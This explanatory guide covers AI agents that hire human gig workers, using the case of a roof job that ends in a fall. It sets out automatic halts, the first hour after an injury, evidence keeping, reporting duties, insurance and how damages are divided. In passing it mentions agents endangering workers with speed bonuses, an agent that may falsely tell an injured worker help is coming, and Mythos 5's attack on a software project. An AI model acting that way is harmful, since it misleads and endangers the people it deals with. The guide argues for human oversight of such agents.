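An agent should never offer extra money for finishing early, and its deadlines should leave time to wait out rain. Domino's used to promise American customers a discount if their pizza took more than 30 minutes. In 1993 a St. Louis jury awarded a woman nearly $79 million after a Domino's delivery driver ran a red light and hit her car, and the company dropped the guarantee within days. Domino's had always said it did not want its drivers to speed. An agent sends the same mixed message if it writes "take care" and then offers $20 for photographs by three o'clock.

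#### Automatic halts

Before a job run by software begins, the deployer and the worker have to agree that certain events end the work, whether or not a message gets through. The agreement serves the same purpose as a train's dead man's handle, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go. It is needed because software cannot physically stop a person, and a written order to stop does not always work, as the snack run showed. On RentAHuman, a worker may not see such an order for hours.

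| Event | What the software does | What the worker has agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| **The worker misses a check-in** | Phones the worker, and alerts the responsible person after five minutes | Stop, and make contact before carrying on |
| **The responsible person cannot be reached** | Calls the substitute and suspends the deadline | Stop if neither of them answers |
| **The agent goes offline** | A separate program tells the worker and the responsible person | Phone the responsible person |
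| **Conditions change**, such as rain, a fallen cable or an angry tenant | Suspends the job until a human restarts it | Move somewhere safe first and report it afterwards |
| **The agent wants a new place, method or deadline** | Holds the message until a human approves it | Keep to the original instructions |

These rules should run in ordinary software outside the agent. According to Andon Labs, Luna wrote an employee handbook and had no memory of it four months later. An agent could forget a stop rule in the same way. The worker should also have a copy of the rules, because the worker may be the first to notice that the agent has stopped responding.

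The system will raise false alarms when batteries die or people forget to tap. If most alarms are false, the responsible person will start ignoring them, and the deployer should then change the timing rather than switch off the alarm.

### The first hour after an injury

Suppose the roof worker has just fallen, and the agent's only information is that the photographs have not arrived. Without human intervention, it might send a reminder, dispute the payment or hire someone else to climb the same roof. Luna's hasty search for a replacement suggests that the last is a real possibility.

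Emergency help comes first. The job page should show the worker the local emergency number and the exact address, since people in pain often cannot say where they are. If the worker reports an injury, or misses a check-in and does not answer the phone, the software should ring the responsible person until someone picks up, without waiting for the agent to decide how serious the problem is. In the United States, a 911 call goes to dispatchers near the caller, so before the job starts, a responsible person in another city should find the direct number for dispatchers near the job.

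A human then takes over completely. The software should block the agent from messaging the worker, because the agent may invent plausible details under pressure and falsely tell an injured person that an ambulance is coming or that insurance will cover everything. The software should also cancel any similar jobs the agent has posted and alert anyone already doing one. The responsible person should release the fee, contact the worker's family if the worker agrees, and stay in touch after the first day.

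Companies often avoid apologising for fear it will count against them in court. In England, the Compensation Act 2006 provides that an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence. Many American states give some protection to expressions of sympathy, but often not to admissions of fault made with them. A company can safely say "I am so sorry this happened, and we will pay you for today" almost everywhere.

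#### Keeping the evidence

The deployer should copy the following to a place the agent cannot alter:

- the manager's original request and the agent's standing instructions;
- every version of the job post, and every message to the worker or to other agents;
- the information the agent looked up, such as the forecast, and when it did so;
- the check-in record, including failed calls;
- the name and exact version of the model, and its settings.

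The model's version matters because developers replace models every few months, and a newer one may behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute could replay Mythos 5's attack on a software project partly because it had a detailed record of the model's inputs. The deployer should also ask the platform and both developers to keep their records, but the deployer may have the only copy if a contract bars a developer from storing them.

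A deployer that lets its logs expire because it fears a lawsuit may weaken its own defence. Under the American federal rules, if a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable. A 30-day deletion policy is far too short, because an injured person generally has two years to sue in California and three in England, and sometimes longer if an illness appears later.

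A human should write the incident report. The agent can supply the timeline, but its explanation of why it sent someone onto the roof is no more reliable than the reasoning behind that decision. Even a neutral AI summary can be wrong. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), no direct harm has yet occurred, but according to the explanation underneath, the system has directly led to violations of labour rights.

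#### Telling the authorities

Suppose a worker falls and breaks a leg, and the injury requires immediate admission to hospital. Whether anyone has to report the fall depends on the country and, in the United States, on the worker's legal status.

| | Is the fall reportable? | Who reports it, and when | Does it count if the worker is a contractor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | Yes, as are most broken bones | The employer, or for self-employed people usually the business that controls the premises; without delay, with a full report within ten days | Yes |
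| **Australia (model law)** | Yes, if the worker needs immediate treatment as an in-patient | The business whose work led to the injury; immediately | Yes |
| **United States (federal)** | Yes, if the worker is an employee admitted as an in-patient | The employer; within 24 hours, or eight for a death | No |

The British rule is hard to apply to the roof job because a tenant lives in the house, which may make it unclear who controls the premises. The property company should report the fall anyway, because an unnecessary report is only a small burden. In Australia, whoever manages or controls the workplace must also leave the site undisturbed until an inspector arrives or gives permission, except to help the injured person or make the place safe.

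Safety regulators may never learn of an American contractor's fall. That is also bad for the next worker, because nobody will notice if the same agent keeps sending people onto roofs. The deployer should at least tell the platform, and should tell its own insurer immediately, since some policies do not pay for accidents reported late.

Once the European Union's rules for high-risk AI apply, developers will have to report serious harm to health to the authorities. A deployer that finds out first will have to tell the developer. If hiring software of this kind counts as high-risk, these duties will apply whether or not the injured person is an employee.

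### Insurance for the injury

Contractors usually fall outside American workers' compensation because employers usually pay premiums as a percentage of payroll, which does not include contractors. Rates are higher for dangerous trades such as roofing. An established roofing firm can buy its own insurance, but someone who occasionally earns $60 through an app would need to do many jobs to cover the premium.

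An injured worker who was hired as a contractor but might legally be an employee should claim workers' compensation quickly, because employees in California normally have 30 days to notify the employer. If the employer was illegally uninsured, a state fund can pay the benefits and then try to recover the money from the employer.

For a true contractor, the closest substitute for workers' compensation is occupational accident insurance. It pays for treatment and part of the lost earnings, up to a limit, without proof of fault. Proposition 22, a ballot measure that Californians passed in 2020, requires ride-hailing and delivery companies in the state to buy it for their drivers. The policy must cover at least $1 million in medical expenses and about two-thirds of lost earnings while a driver is off work. The measure does not apply to odd jobs, but a platform or deployer can buy similar cover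 voluntarily.

Public schemes elsewhere cover more of an injured contractor's losses. A British contractor would get free hospital treatment, though little for lost income. New Zealand's accident scheme goes furthest. It covers everyone, including self-employed people, regardless of fault, and pays up to 80% of lost earnings. In exchange, people with covered injuries cannot sue for compensation. If the roof had been in Auckland, the worker could have received these payments without establishing who owed a duty of care.

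The deployer's ordinary liability insurance is a slower source of compensation, because the injured worker may have to either accept a lower settlement or wait years for a court to find the deployer liable.

### Dividing the damages

Suppose, with invented figures, that the fall costs the worker $200,000, made up of $90,000 for treatment, $30,000 in lost earnings, and $80,000 for pain and lasting disability. A court finds all the parties partly at fault and divides the blame as follows:

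| | Share of fault | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker** | 20% | $40,000 |
| **Deployer** | 45% | $90,000 |
| **Platform** | 15% | $30,000 |
| **Developer** | 20% | $40,000 |

For simplicity, the two technology firms count as one developer here. The worker bears the loss that matches his or her own share of the fault and recovers the rest:

$200,000 × (1 − 0.20) = $160,000

Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still generally bar a worker from recovering any damages if the worker's own carelessness contributed to the injury. Most other American states reduce the award, but many of them refuse it entirely to a worker who bears more than half of the blame.

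If every defendant can pay, the worker gets the full $160,000. But an AI agent's deployer may have very little money. The Stockholm café drew 50 to 80 customers a day in its first weeks. By November it recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of them the cost of running Mona matched or exceeded the takings (*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, Tuutti, 2026). A business like that could not pay $90,000 without insurance or a wealthier company behind it. The worker also can't collect from a deployer they can't identify.

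The rule the court applies determines who bears the missing $90,000. Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share, so the worker can collect $30,000 from the platform and $40,000 from the developer, or $70,000 in total. Under *joint liability*, the worker can collect the full $160,000 from any defendant, and the defendants have to divide the loss among themselves.

California compromises by applying joint liability to financial losses and several liability to pain and similar harm. The worker would recover 80% of the $120,000 in treatment and lost earnings, which is $96,000, plus 35% of the $80,000 for pain and disability, which is $28,000. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 model law, offers another compromise. It spreads the missing share over everyone else, including the worker, in proportion to their fault.

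| Rule, if the deployer pays nothing | Platform pays | Developer pays | Worker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Several liability** | $30,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| **California's mixed rule** | $53,143 | $70,857 | $124,000 |
| **Missing share spread over everyone** | $54,545 | $72,727 | $127,273 |
| **Joint liability** | $68,571 | $91,429 | $160,000 |

The table assumes that the platform and the developer split any extra cost in proportion to their fault. England and Australia generally apply joint liability to personal injuries. American states vary widely, and some impose it only on defendants whose share of the fault is above a threshold such as 50%. Nobody in this example reaches 50%, so in those states the worker's recovery would return to $70,000.

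Joint liability is probably the better rule for jobs that software hands out to strangers. Platforms and developers will object, fairly, that a platform that was 15% to blame would pay more than twice its share because its customer had no money. But somebody has to bear the loss, and several liability puts it on the worker with the broken leg. The worker had no way of knowing whether the company named on the job post was solvent, while the platform chose to accept this deployer and could have asked for proof of insurance or a deposit. Joint liability also gives platforms a reason to turn away uninsured deployers before anyone gets hurt.

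A worker who wins full damages may still end up with less than a modest insurance policy would have paid. American injury lawyers commonly take about a third of what they win, which would leave the worker about $107,000 of the $160,000, possibly after years. An accident policy that covered the treatment and two-thirds of the lost earnings would pay $110,000, starting within weeks. If the worker also won damages, the insurer might be entitled to recover some of what it had paid.
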